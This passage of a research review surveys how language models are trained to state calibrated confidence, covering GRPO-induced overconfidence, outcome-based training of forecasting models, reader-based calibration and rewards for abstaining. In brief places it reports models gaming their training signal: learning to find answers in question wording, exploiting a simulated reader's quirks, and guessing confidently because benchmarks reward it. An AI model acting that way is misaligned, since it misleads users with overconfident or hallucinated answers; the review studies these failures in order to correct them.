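| MBPP, sets of three | 1.38 | 251 | 48% | 0.37 |

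The sets contained more correct answers and took less than half as many tokens, because the model reasoned through the problem only once. On DDXPlus, however, the first answer was less accurate, which matters if a user reads only that one.

On HotpotQA, calibration got worse. The model tended to make its three confidences add up to 1, although fewer than 30% of the sets contained the right answer. A calibrated model would have left most of the probability for answers it had not listed. The reward penalises this overconfidence, but the policy apparently almost never sampled smaller totals, so training had little better to reinforce. GRPO had failed in much the same way on Yaldiz and colleagues' decision tokens.

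### Do the probabilities carry information?

Some of the models above do little better than a model that states its average accuracy for every answer. Such a model would also have a low ECE. On DDXPlus, single-answer RLCR had an ECE of 0.02 and a Brier score of 0.24 for its top answer. A model that was right 55% of the time and always stated 55% would have a Brier score of about 0.25. The symptoms may not allow better predictions, but a doctor would still learn little more from the individual probabilities than from the overall success rate.

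On HotpotQA, RLCR's Brier score of 0.21 improves on the 0.235 that always stating the average accuracy would give, but this gain is much less impressive than the drop in ECE from 0.37 to 0.03. The trivia results are better. Before training, Bani-Harouni and colleagues' model mostly stated 8 or more out of 10. Afterwards its scores covered a much wider range, and their AUROC of 0.86 means that correct answers tended to get higher scores than incorrect ones. A model probably has better evidence about whether it knows a fact than about how an ambiguous case will turn out.

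### Accuracy and transfer

RLCR's accuracy was within about a point of RLVR's in Damani and colleagues' own tests on familiar data, and Tan and colleagues found only slightly larger losses. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* reports less favourable results with Qwen3-8B, where existing calibration methods improved calibration but lowered accuracy. The loss of accuracy therefore seems to depend on the model and the task. All the models in these studies have at most 9 billion parameters, so the results don't show how much accuracy a leading model would lose.

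Supervised training before reinforcement learning can improve calibration but lower accuracy. Damani and colleagues first trained a model on 500 examples of uncertainty analysis written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, and then applied RLCR on mathematics. On unfamiliar datasets, this model had an ECE of 0.18, compared with 0.25 for RLCR alone, but its accuracy was 43.8%, compared with 50.9%, possibly because the supervised stage made it forget other skills.

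*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) had more success with a supervised stage designed for calibration. Adding this stage before reinforcement learning improved the average calibration of five reinforcement-learning methods, and average accuracy rose by more than a point on both familiar and unfamiliar tests. On its own, the stage made the model worse at ranking its answers on unfamiliar questions, and AUROC fell from 65.7% to 61.2%.

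Calibration also transfers only partly to new kinds of question. RLCR's ECE of 0.21 on unfamiliar datasets is the lowest in its table, but a user who sees "80%" on a new topic still can't take the number literally. Training on trivia with Rewarding Doubt reduced ECE on medical exam questions from 0.45 to 0.11. On CommonsenseQA, ECE did not improve (0.28 before, 0.29 after), although AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.64. The model's confidence scores had become better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but were no closer to its actual accuracy.

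### Calibration after training

Developers who only want a probability for each answer could leave the model unchanged and calibrate the probabilities afterwards. Simple rescaling would have helped little on HotpotQA, though, because the RLVR model stated almost complete certainty every time.

A separate classifier is a stronger alternative. Damani and colleagues trained a second 7-billion-parameter model to read each question and the RLVR model's solution and estimate the chance that the answer was right. On mathematics, it had the same ECE as RLCR (0.10) and a better AUROC (0.78 against 0.67). After training on mathematics, the better of two classifiers also matched RLCR's Brier score of 0.28 on unfamiliar datasets. After training on HotpotQA, RLCR did better on unfamiliar datasets, with a Brier score of 0.21 against 0.27 for the better classifier.

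The classifier's drawback is that it requires running a second large model on every answer. A linear probe needs far less compute, but it transferred badly. Bani-Harouni and colleagues' probe had a slightly lower ECE than Rewarding Doubt on trivia, but its ECE was 0.48 on CommonsenseQA and 0.21 on medical questions, compared with 0.29 and 0.11 for Rewarding Doubt. A probe or a classifier may well be enough for a single stable task with many checked answers. The case for changing the reward is stronger when the questions vary, or when the model itself has to report its confidence to the user.

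## Training forecasters on real outcomes

A mathematics problem has the same right answer every time someone checks it, but a forecast of whether a central bank will cut interest rates next month can be checked against only one outcome. That outcome shows whether the bank cut rates, but not how likely the cut was.

Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and one model predicts 70% while another predicts 90%. If the event happens, their Brier penalties are 0.09 and 0.01, so the overconfident model scores better. If it doesn't happen, the penalties are 0.49 and 0.81. The model that predicted 70% has the lower average penalty (0.21 against 0.25), but it takes many events to show the difference.

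Outcomes also come late. Waiting months for each reward would make training very slow, so developers mostly use events that are already over and hide everything published after a chosen date from the model. This is possible because a language model's training data stop at some point, and the model has no knowledge of events after that.

### The pipeline and an early version of it

A training example starts with a question that has a deadline and clear rules for settling it. The program picks an earlier cut-off date and retrieves news published before it. The model reads the news, reasons in writing and states a probability. The program then scores that probability against the outcome, usually with the Brier or logarithmic score.

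In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built most of this pipeline without reinforcement learning. They gathered 5,516 yes-or-no questions from five forecasting platforms. For each question, a language model wrote search queries, and GPT-3.5 rated the retrieved articles and summarised the relevant ones.

To get training data, they had models make many forecasts and kept those that scored better than the crowd, the combined forecast of a platform's users. This kind of selection rewards lucky overconfidence. In the example above, it would keep a forecast of 90% over a crowd forecast of 70% seven times out of ten. Halawi and colleagues saw the danger, so they dropped forecasts more than 15 percentage points from the crowd's and averaged the rest with it. They then fine-tuned GPT-4 on 6,000 of the surviving examples and tested the system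 on 914 later questions:

| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, no news and no fine-tuning | 0.206 |
| GPT-4 with news | 0.186 |
| Full system, with news and fine-tuning | 0.179 |
| Crowd | 0.149 |

The news helped about three times as much as the fine-tuning.

A year later, Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger (2025), in *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future*, trained a model without using crowd forecasts. They ranked pairs of the model's own forecasts by which came closer to the outcome, then trained it on these pairs with direct preference optimisation. Accuracy rose by 7–10% over both the original model and a control trained on randomised labels, so the model must have learned something from the outcomes themselves. But a ranking records only which forecast was closer, not by how much, so it would also favour 90% over 70% most of the time.

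### Reinforcement learning on Polymarket questions

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, rewarded a model directly for the probability it stated. They used 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens. For each question, they picked a random date between its opening and scheduled close and gave the model news headlines from before that date. The model was a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Its reward was minus the Brier score, or −1 if it failed to state a probability.

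Ordinary GRPO made this model highly overconfident. It put 39% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%, many of them at exactly 0 or 1. When it was asked whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event, its response described the chance as "almost zero" and gave a probability of 0.000.

Turtel and colleagues tried two fixes. They removed GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards, and they separately tried ReMax, an algorithm that subtracts a baseline from each reward and also doesn't divide. Without the division, only 8% of GRPO's forecasts were extreme, but some answers mixed Chinese with English or broke down into gibberish. The researchers therefore penalized gibberish, stray passages in other languages and missing explanations. They also trained on the questions only once, in date order, because a second pass led to severe overfitting.

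For the final models, they added about 100,000 automatically generated questions. The test used 1,265 later Polymarket questions, and an answer without a usable probability counted as 50%:

| Forecaster | Brier score | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Original 14-billion-parameter model | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| ReMax, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
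| OpenAI o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

After training, a small model forecast slightly better than o1, a leading reasoning model at the time, although only the ReMax version's lead was statistically significant. Both models still did much worse than the market.

The trading test checked whether the forecasts contained information that the market price did not reflect. For every question, a simulated trader bought one share of whichever side was underpriced according to the model's forecast, paying the last quoted price plus one cent for costs. The ReMax model made $52 on shares that cost $433, and o1 made $39. A model can profit this way even if its probabilities are less accurate than the market's, because the bet depends only on whether the forecast is above or below the price. Nearly all the profit came from questions that the market priced between 40% and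 60%.

The $52 profit is unlikely to be luck. If the prices were right and the questions unrelated, chance would typically move the total by about $14 either way. But all the models made money, including the untrained one, whose Brier score was much worse than the market's. Some of the profit may come from the test itself, for example from old quotes at which nobody would have sold.

### Why GRPO exaggerates chances

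*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) explains why the division does so much damage. Suppose again that the event has a 70% chance, and that half the forecasts in a GRPO group are 70% and the other half 90%. The reward is minus the Brier score.

| | Event happens | Event doesn't happen | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for stating 70% | −0.09 | −0.49 | −0.21 |
| Reward for stating 90% | −0.01 | −0.81 | −0.25 |
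| Advantage of 90%, group mean subtracted | +0.04 | −0.16 | −0.02 |
| Advantage of 90%, also divided by standard deviation | +1 | −1 | +0.40 |

If only the mean is subtracted from the rewards, the overconfident 90% forecast loses four times as much when the event doesn't happen as it gains when it does, so on average training discourages it. The standard deviation of the rewards is 0.04 if the event happens and 0.16 if it doesn't, so dividing by it makes the gain and the loss equal. Training then reinforces the forecast that scores better more often, which is 90%, even though 70% is the better forecast.

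*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the probability that training pushes forecasts toward, instead of the true one. The formula divides each outcome's true probability by the standard deviation of the rewards when that outcome occurs, then rescales the results to add up to 1. In the example, 0.7/0.04 is 17.5 and 0.3/0.16 is about 1.9, so the target is 90%. The target also moves as the policy changes. Once the group's forecasts are 90% and 98%, the target is 97%, so training pushes the forecasts even further from the true 70%. With more than two outcomes, the distortion can also make the probabilities more even or shift probability from one outcome to another.

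Bereket and Leskovec tested this with a logarithmic reward. In a simulation with 20 kinds of event, each with its own true rate, GRPO ended up giving the lowest available probability (1%) to every kind with a true rate below 50% and the highest (99%) to every kind above it. They also trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to predict whether turning down a particular gene in a laboratory experiment would strongly affect a cell.

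| Method | Calibration error, simulation | Calibration error, gene experiments | Accuracy, gene experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 67% |

Accuracy is almost the same in every row, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would miss the problem. The fix involves no tradeoff, and the evidence for it is unusually good because a derivation, a simulation and experiments by separate groups all support it.

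### Questions written from the news

Yes-or-no questions give a noisy training signal, because bad reasoning still has a fair chance of reaching the right answer. They are also scarce, since people have to write them. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) instead generated questions with short free-form answers, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025.

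The questions came from about 248,000 news articles. One language model wrote up to three questions from each article. Another checked that the article settled the answer, picked the best question and rewrote any wording that gave the answer away. Before rewriting, more than 40% of the selected questions contained the answer outright. About 52,000 questions remained after filtering. Training on unfiltered questions made the model worse at forecasting, perhaps because it learned to look for answers in the wording of the questions.

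The model, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, gave one answer and a confidence for each question. Chandak and colleagues first tried the reward from RLCR, which is correctness minus the Brier penalty. The model then answered "Unknown" with a confidence near zero on about 40% of questions. The RLCR reward gives little incentive to guess on hard questions. A guess with a 5% chance of being right, stated with 5% confidence, earns only 0.0025 on average, while "Unknown" with zero confidence earns 0. Adding a second point for a right answer raises the average for the guess to 0.0525. With this change, "Unknown" fell to about 4% of answers, and accuracy improved without any loss of calibration.

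The resulting model, OpenForecaster-8B, had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B on 302 held-out questions from May to August 2025, though several larger models were more accurate. GPT-OSS-120B was clearly better on 449 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus. The gains in calibration carried over to tests of factual knowledge and science.

The evidence on logical consistency is less clear. One measure of contradictory forecasts improved by 44% according to the main text, but by 15% according to the detailed results. The model also got worse at making the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1.

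### Training the search as well

OpenForecaster is given its articles, so the reward can't train it to find better ones. The same is true of the GPT-OSS-120B model that Jeen and colleagues (2026) trained on about 10,000 questions. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) reports that this model scored slightly above Gemini 3 Pro. Training raised the GPT-OSS model's score by 7 points when it had research to read and by 3 when it had none.

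Ye and colleagues trained a model to search for evidence as well as forecast. Their policy, GLM-4.5-Air with 106 billion parameters, writes its own queries, opens articles and runs calculations before it forecasts. It forecasts the same question at several dates, with more news available each time, so one outcome yields several rewards. On 230 later events, training raised accuracy from 41.6% to 50.5% and improved the Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626. This version of the score adds up the errors over all possible outcomes, so it isn't comparable with the earlier figures. Giving every outcome the same probability scores 0.771. Ye and colleagues also swapped the evidence between the trained and untrained models and found that training had improved both the search and the use of its results. This is probably the strongest of the 2026 results, although the untrained model was only a little better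 than uniform guessing.

Afifi and colleagues trained a smaller Qwen model in a similar way on 2,113 Polymarket questions and claim that it beat every frontier model they tested. It scored 0.254 on 265 questions, and the runner-up, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 0.256. In Turtel and colleagues' larger test, even a gap of 0.010 over o1 was not significant, so a gap of 0.002 is no evidence of a difference. A model that answered 50% every time would score 0.25, which is better than both. The researchers deliberately made the questions hard by leaving out any whose market odds were close to certain, but the market's own forecasts scored 0.189.

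The firmer result is the drop in the model's calibration error from 0.185 to 0.128. The model also submitted forecasts on almost all questions, up from 79%.

One of the published transcripts shows that a single good score is weak evidence of good research. The question was whether Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by 30 June 2026. The trained model searched for his positions in the 2024 campaign and failed to open either page it tried. It then answered 20%. No meeting took place, so the forecast earned a reward of 0.96 out of 1 despite the poor research.

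Outcome training has spread to finance. *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (2026) reports that a 30-billion-parameter model trained to investigate and predict stock returns scored 54.7 on the paper's own test, again only slightly above the best frontier model, which scored 52.4.

### Leaks and borrowed prices

A forecaster will seem more accurate than it is if its sources contain information from after the forecast date. This can happen, for example, when news sites update old articles or search engines rank pages using later events. Turtel and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 flag questions whose headlines revealed too much, and removed them from the test. Chandak and colleagues avoided search engines and used fixed monthly snapshots of the news, stopping a month before each question's resolution date. Afifi and colleagues needed live search, so they blocked prediction-market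 sites, filtered pages by date and had another language model judge the remaining pages.

The choice of questions can also leak answers. If a researcher in June collects every settled question of the form "Will this happen by December?", all the answers will be yes, because the answer can't be settled as no until December. Turtel and colleagues therefore restricted their test to questions whose scheduled close had already passed. For the same reason, Halawi and colleagues based their cut-off dates on the scheduled close rather than the day the question was settled.

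These precautions are sensible, but filtering can't guarantee that no information about the outcomes gets through. The only complete protection is to forecast events that haven't happened yet. *FutureWorld* (2026) trains on a live stream of questions about such events, so the rewards arrive only after the outcomes are known.

Another worry is that a model may copy the market. When Afifi and colleagues let the models see the market price, all the models, trained or not, moved close to the crowd's score, and none reliably beat it. Removing the price worsened the frontier models' Brier scores by 0.055 to 0.075, several times the effect of any training. Comparing models that can see prices with models that can't is therefore close to useless. Turtel and colleagues' trading test partly addresses this worry, because a model that only copied the price would lose the cost of each trade.

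*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) argues for deliberately training models to match the prices of heavily traded markets, because outcomes are so noisy. In the opening example, if the market price is 70%, a forecast of 70% always gets a penalty of 0 and a forecast of 90% always gets 0.04. That difference equals the average difference that outcomes would give, but without the luck. Training also doesn't have to wait for the event. However, the model learns the market's mistakes too, and the training doesn't reward it for improving on the market.

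### Comparison with human forecasters

In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead of every AI system, and projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027. It may happen sooner. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) recounts that in July the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI systems had probably caught up with skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's ongoing set of forecasting questions. The author works with Preseen, a forecasting startup, but had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

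On 5 September an AI won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. AI systems also came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. The forecasters entered before the events happened, so leaked news can't explain the result.

It is weaker evidence about judgment, though. The people who enter are not necessarily the world's best, and the questions cover only about four months. Points went to whoever was closest for longest, which favors a program that can monitor sources continuously. Preseen's system, for instance, monitored Vatican newsletters for a question about the Pope's travels. Success on ordinary questions also doesn't guarantee success on conditional ones, such as how a change of policy would affect crime. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI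 systems did much worse on conditional questions about a year earlier, and that experts still rate AI systems below the top human forecasters.

Reports of trading profits deserve even more caution. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, another prediction market. That was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, and any list of record returns will include some that were partly due to luck.

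Outcome training probably doesn't explain most of this progress. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a leading AI forecaster as usually a general model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, inside a scaffold, a program that guides it through a long research process. General models without such scaffolds are only about six months behind. The cup's winner, Jeffrey Liang, beat four startups that had together raised more than $15 million. He spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on his system, which would pay for little training of a large model.

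Some of the startups learn from outcomes by changing the scaffold instead of the model's weights. They replay past events to a model that has no memory of them and see which instructions and data sources would have given better forecasts. At least one company also has experience with reinforcement learning, since Toby Shevlane, a cofounder of the startup Mantic according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, is one of Jeen's co-authors. It is still unclear how much reinforcement learning on outcomes would improve the strongest general models, because the published gains come mostly from smaller models that started well behind them.

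## Confidence judged by the decisions it leads to

A forecasting contest ranks probabilities by how close they come to the outcomes, but people use forecasts to make decisions. Suppose a fruit grower hears that the chance of frost tonight is 15%. Covering the trees on a night without frost wastes $100. Leaving them uncovered on a frosty night costs $900 more than covering them would have. At 15%, the expected loss is $85 from covering and $135 from not covering, so the grower should cover the trees. The same is true whenever the chance of frost is above 10%. Forecasts of 12% and 80% lead to the same action, so the difference between them has no value to the grower tonight.

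### The Brier score as an average over decisions

Every yes-or-no decision of this kind has its own threshold. If we scale the two losses to add up to 1 and call the loss from a false alarm (acting when nothing happens) *t*, the loss from a miss is 1 − *t*. Acting is then better when the probability of the event is above *t*, which is 0.1 for the grower.

Now suppose that many people act on the same forecast *q*, and that their thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

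- If the event doesn't happen, everyone with a threshold below *q* has acted for nothing and loses *t*. The average loss is the integral of *t* from 0 to *q*, which is q²/2.
- If the event happens, everyone with a threshold above *q* has failed to act and loses 1 − *t*. The average loss is the integral of 1 − *t* from *q* to 1, which is (1 − q)²/2.

The Brier penalties are q² and (1 − q)², so the Brier score is twice the average loss from a yes-or-no decision over all thresholds.

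A wrong forecast harms only the people whose thresholds lie between the forecast and the true probability. If the true chance is 15% and the forecast is 35%, someone with a threshold of 25% acts when they shouldn't and loses 0.10 on average. Someone with a threshold of 10% or 60% loses nothing.

The average can mislead someone who cares mainly about one threshold. A forecast of 9% is worse for the grower than one of 35%, because at 9% the grower leaves the trees uncovered. Yet the 9% forecast adds only 0.0036 to the expected Brier score, while the 35% forecast adds 0.04. A developer who knows the threshold should test the decisions made at that threshold. An average over thresholds makes more sense for a general chatbot, whose users face many different decisions.

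### Paragraphs scored by a reader's forecast

A chatbot's user usually reads a paragraph rather than a single probability, and has to infer from the wording how likely each claim is. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines a model as calibrated if people who read its text can make calibrated forecasts about related questions. The definition builds on an earlier proof that a reader with calibrated forecasts can correctly estimate the expected loss of different ways of deciding, and does best by acting on the forecasts.

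Following real readers through to their decisions would be very slow, so the training uses trivia questions and a simulated reader:

1. **Query.** Claude 2 turns a question into an open-ended request, such as a request to write about the famous novel whose young hero hides in an apple barrel on board ship.
2. **Supervised stage.** Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, writes eight paragraphs for each of 10,000 queries. Claude merges each set of eight into one paragraph and attaches a confidence to each claim according to how often it appeared. The researchers fine-tune Llama 2 on the merged paragraphs.
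3. **Reader.** Claude reads paragraphs and forecasts the answers to the original questions, ignoring what it already knows. Two smaller models learn to imitate it. One lists the possible answers in a paragraph, and the other gives each a probability.
4. **Reinforcement learning.** The writer produces a paragraph, and PPO rewards it with the logarithm of the probability that the simulated reader gives to the right answer. A KL penalty discourages the writer from exploiting the reader's quirks.

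If the reader gives *Treasure Island* a probability of 60%, the reward is −0.51, and at 5% it is −3.00. The log score encouraged deliberate mistakes when Tan and colleagues applied it to a model's confidence in its own answer. It doesn't do so here, because a paragraph that names only a wrong book leaves the right one with a probability of zero.

Band and colleagues compared the result with a version of Llama 2 that they had trained by PPO only to give right answers. Each cell shows accuracy and then the expected calibration error (ECE) of the reader's forecasts:

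| Test | Reader | Trained for accuracy | Supervised stage only | With the reader's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | People | 59.6%, 0.404 | 57.4%, 0.163 | 60.1%, 0.116 |
| TriviaQA | Claude | 63.3%, 0.367 | 61.0%, 0.166 | 64.7%, 0.108 |
| Science exams (SciQ) | Claude | 56.1%, 0.439 | 54.9%, 0.313 | 56.9%, 0.213 |
| Biomedical questions (BioASQ) | Claude | 38.0%, 0.620 | 38.5%, 0.389 | 38.9%, 0.342 |
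| Biographies, claim by claim | Claude | 39.9%, 0.601 | 44.5%, 0.301 | 46.8%, 0.266 |

The first comparison is less impressive than it looks because the accuracy-trained model writes without expressing doubt. Readers therefore take its claims as certain, and its ECE is about equal to its error rate. Most of the improvement on trivia comes from the supervised stage, which teaches the model to state any confidence at all. Reinforcement learning then reduces ECE further on every test, including subjects outside the trivia training, but calibration on biomedical questions is still poor.

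The human test is also narrower than a test of whether people made better decisions. Crowdworkers received a question, its correct answer and a paragraph. They recorded how likely the paragraph made its top answer sound and whether that answer was right. They were told to read literally and ignore what they knew. Band and colleagues chose 15 of 117 applicants, then dropped five whose labels no longer agreed well with Claude's. Dropping them would tend to make people and the simulated reader look more alike. Many of the confidence statements were percentages, which are easy to read off. The test gives good evidence that the training works for readers other than the simulated one, but little evidence of how people would interpret "I'm fairly sure" or what they would do next.

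### Answers that a listener should believe

People also judge confidence from tone and detail. *LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) trains a model on whether a simulated listener accepts or rejects its answers, so the training signal can depend on any of these cues.

One language model, the speaker, wrote ten responses to each of 10,000 trivia questions. A second, the listener, estimated how likely it was to accept each response. The researchers blanked out the answer itself, because the listener otherwise found it hard to ignore its own knowledge. They counted a response as accepted if the listener's probability was above the median, 0.66, and ranked the outcomes as follows:

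- best: the listener accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one
- worse: the listener rejects a right answer
- worst: the listener accepts a wrong answer

These rankings produced about 14,000 preference pairs for direct preference optimisation. Ranking a false acceptance as worse than a false rejection amounts to setting a threshold above 50%, but the ranking doesn't determine how far above.

Training with simulated listeners raised the chance that a right answer sounded more believable than a wrong one from 54% to 74% for Mistral-7B and from 53% to 80% for Llama 3 70B. A control version of Mistral, trained to prefer right answers without any listener, reached only 58%.

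Five people then judged Mistral's answers in a trivia game. After the researchers removed questions whose answers the judges already knew, the counts were:

| Answer and verdict | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right, accepted | 31 | 30 |
| Right, rejected | 6 | 7 |
| Wrong, accepted | 32 | 17 |
| Wrong, rejected | 10 | 24 |

The number of right answers didn't change, but people accepted 41% of the wrong ones instead of 76%. This tests decisions more directly than Band and colleagues' test did, because people had to accept or reject an answer they couldn't check from memory. But the test was very small, and some of the rejected replies presumably gave no answer at all.

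After training, Mistral abstained on 25% of the automatic test questions, up from 0.8%, although none of the training examples contained an abstention. It abstained more often on questions that the original model tended to get wrong. But the simulated listener accepted 55% of its correct answers, down from 76%. On TruthfulQA, the share of truthful answers rose from 27% to 55%, while the share of informative answers fell from 99% to 90%. The trained model could also be rude when it was sure. It gave "Pearl Harbor. Duh." as its rationale for correctly naming the month of the attack.

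### Why tests encourage guessing

Whether a model should abstain more often depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that most tests penalize a wrong answer no more than an abstention. In their first example, DeepSeek-V3 was asked for Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

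Some of these errors begin in pre-training. No pattern connects a person's name to a birthday, so a model can't work out a date it hasn't learned. For such facts, Kalai and colleagues prove that a calibrated pre-trained model's error rate should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear just once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong. A model could avoid these errors by saying "I don't know", but pre-training rewards it for matching the text.

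Later training could correct this, but right-or-wrong grading scores a guess at least as high as an abstention, however unsure the model is. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks graded this way and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but could still score an abstention below a flawed answer. They conclude that adding a few tests for hallucination won't help much while the main leaderboards reward guessing.

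Their remedy is to instruct the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, because a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a mistake loses *t*/(1 − *t*). At *t* = 0.75, this formula gives a penalty of 3, although the paper prints 2. An answer with an 80% chance of being right then earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, while one with a 60% chance earns −0.6. At 75%, answering earns 0 on average, the same as abstaining.

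Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on each of 60 questions and a 30% chance on each of another 40. If it answers everything, it should get 66 right and 34 wrong. If it abstains on the 40 harder questions, it should get 54 right and 6 wrong. Under ordinary grading, which gives one point for each right answer and no penalty for wrong ones, answering everything scores 66 and abstaining scores 54. With the penalty of 3 points for each wrong answer, answering everything scores −36 and abstaining scores 36.

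Stating the confidence threshold for answering matters as much as penalising mistakes. If tests penalise mistakes without saying how much, one model may do best on a lenient test and another on a strict one. If the instructions state the threshold, a single model can in principle do best on all of them by answering exactly when its chance of being right is above that threshold. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration. A tester can check it by comparing accuracy and error rates at different thresholds, without asking the model for a probability.

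The argument about incentives is sound for a model that maximises its test score. Kalai and colleagues don't test how much hallucination would fall if the benchmarks changed. The size of the fall depends on how closely developers train towards the benchmarks.

### Training models to abstain

The same incentives can be built directly into the reward. *TruthRL* (2025) uses GRPO with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, which is Kalai and colleagues' rule at a threshold of 50%. Abstention quickly fell to nearly zero under a two-way reward that treated it as failure, but the model kept abstaining on some questions under the three-way reward. Abstention became less common where another sampled reply was right, and more common where the other replies were wrong.

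A fixed threshold of 50% won't suit every user. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, tried to train one model for all thresholds. They drew a random threshold *t* for each mathematics problem, stated it in the prompt and applied the matching penalty for wrong answers. This failed with the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which refused to answer about equally often at every threshold, and too often even at *t* = 0, where a wrong guess carried no penalty.

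The researchers blame a noisy training signal. GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation may also have contributed, if their runs used it. When half the replies in a group give the same answer and half abstain, the division gives that answer an advantage of +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong, whether the penalty is 1 or 9. On such groups, training favours answering whenever the chance of being right is above 50%, regardless of the stated threshold.

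Their second method worked better. The model always answers and states a confidence, and a program withholds the answer if that confidence is below the user's threshold *t*. To train the model, they rescaled the rewards to 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 2*t* − 1 for abstaining, which leaves the best choice at each threshold unchanged. They then averaged the reward over all thresholds. For a stated confidence *q*, the average is 2*q* − *q*² if the answer is right and −*q*² if it is wrong. This equals correctness minus the Brier penalty, which is the reward in RLCR. Training with RLCR therefore prepares a model for a user whose threshold is not yet known.

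Wu and colleagues at ByteDance measured how much abstention improved the ratio of right to wrong answers on difficult competition problems, averaging over abstention thresholds. On a logarithmic scale, the gain was 0.806 for a small model and 0.207 for GPT-5. If the logarithms are natural, the ratio rose by a factor of about 2.2 for the small model and 1.2 for GPT-5. Each gain is relative to the model's own ratio when it answers everything, so the small model didn't necessarily make fewer mistakes than GPT-5. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, the small model's calibration error was similar to those of Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it answered far fewer questions correctly. PPO's critic, which already learns to predict the reward, also provided strong confidence estimates.

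Keeping the answer and the confidence separate also lets the reader see an uncertain answer that might be useful, which "I don't know" would hide. If the best diagnosis has a 40% chance of being right, a doctor choosing a treatment needs to reject it, but one choosing the next test may want to hear it. Band and colleagues point out that an abstention gives the reader no plausible claims and no idea how likely they are. Refusing to answer makes more sense when the software must act automatically or when users are likely to ignore the stated confidence.

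### A score for answer-or-abstain decisions

Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, use the same idea to evaluate models. Their Behavioral Alignment Score (BAS) takes Kalai and colleagues' points and averages them over every threshold from 0 to 1. A user accepts an answer if its stated confidence *q* is at least as high as their threshold, so the score is

right answer: q

wrong answer: q + log(1 − q)

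A right answer stated with 99% confidence earns 0.99, while a wrong one loses 0.19 at 50% confidence, 1.40 at 90% and 3.62 at 99%. The average score is highest when the model states its true chance of being right. A model that states zero confidence in every answer scores 0, so a negative score means the average user would do better to ignore the model.

All twelve models that Wu and colleagues at Oxford tested had negative scores on SimpleQA. On medical exam questions, the larger models had positive scores and almost no calibration error. On competition mathematics, GPT-4o got 11.7% of the answers right and scored −5.06. The open model GPT-oss got 75% right and scored 0.57. These are older models, so the differences between types of question are more informative than the ranking of the models.

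Scores as low as GPT-4o's depend heavily on how close to 100% a model's stated confidence gets. A model with GPT-4o's accuracy would score about −5.1 if it always stated 99.9% confidence, but −3.1 if it always stated 99%. Few users would act differently on those two confidence levels. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) likewise notes that a single wrong answer given with near certainty can dominate the score.

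The cause is the choice of units. BAS fixes the value of a right answer at 1 and lets the penalty for a wrong one grow without limit, so an even average over thresholds gives strict users far more influence. With false alarms costing *t* and misses 1 − *t*, as in the frost example, the scores weight the thresholds as follows, relative to a threshold of 50%:

| Score | 10% | 50% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
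| Brier | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Logarithmic | 2.8 | 1 | 2.8 | 25 |
| BAS | 0.6 | 1 | 5 | 50 |

Weighting strict thresholds heavily may be right for medical advice, but it suits brainstorming poorly. Training with this weighting can also reduce accuracy. The BAS formula is the same as the Brier–log hybrid, the reward that sharply reduced accuracy on one mathematics dataset in Tan and colleagues' tests.

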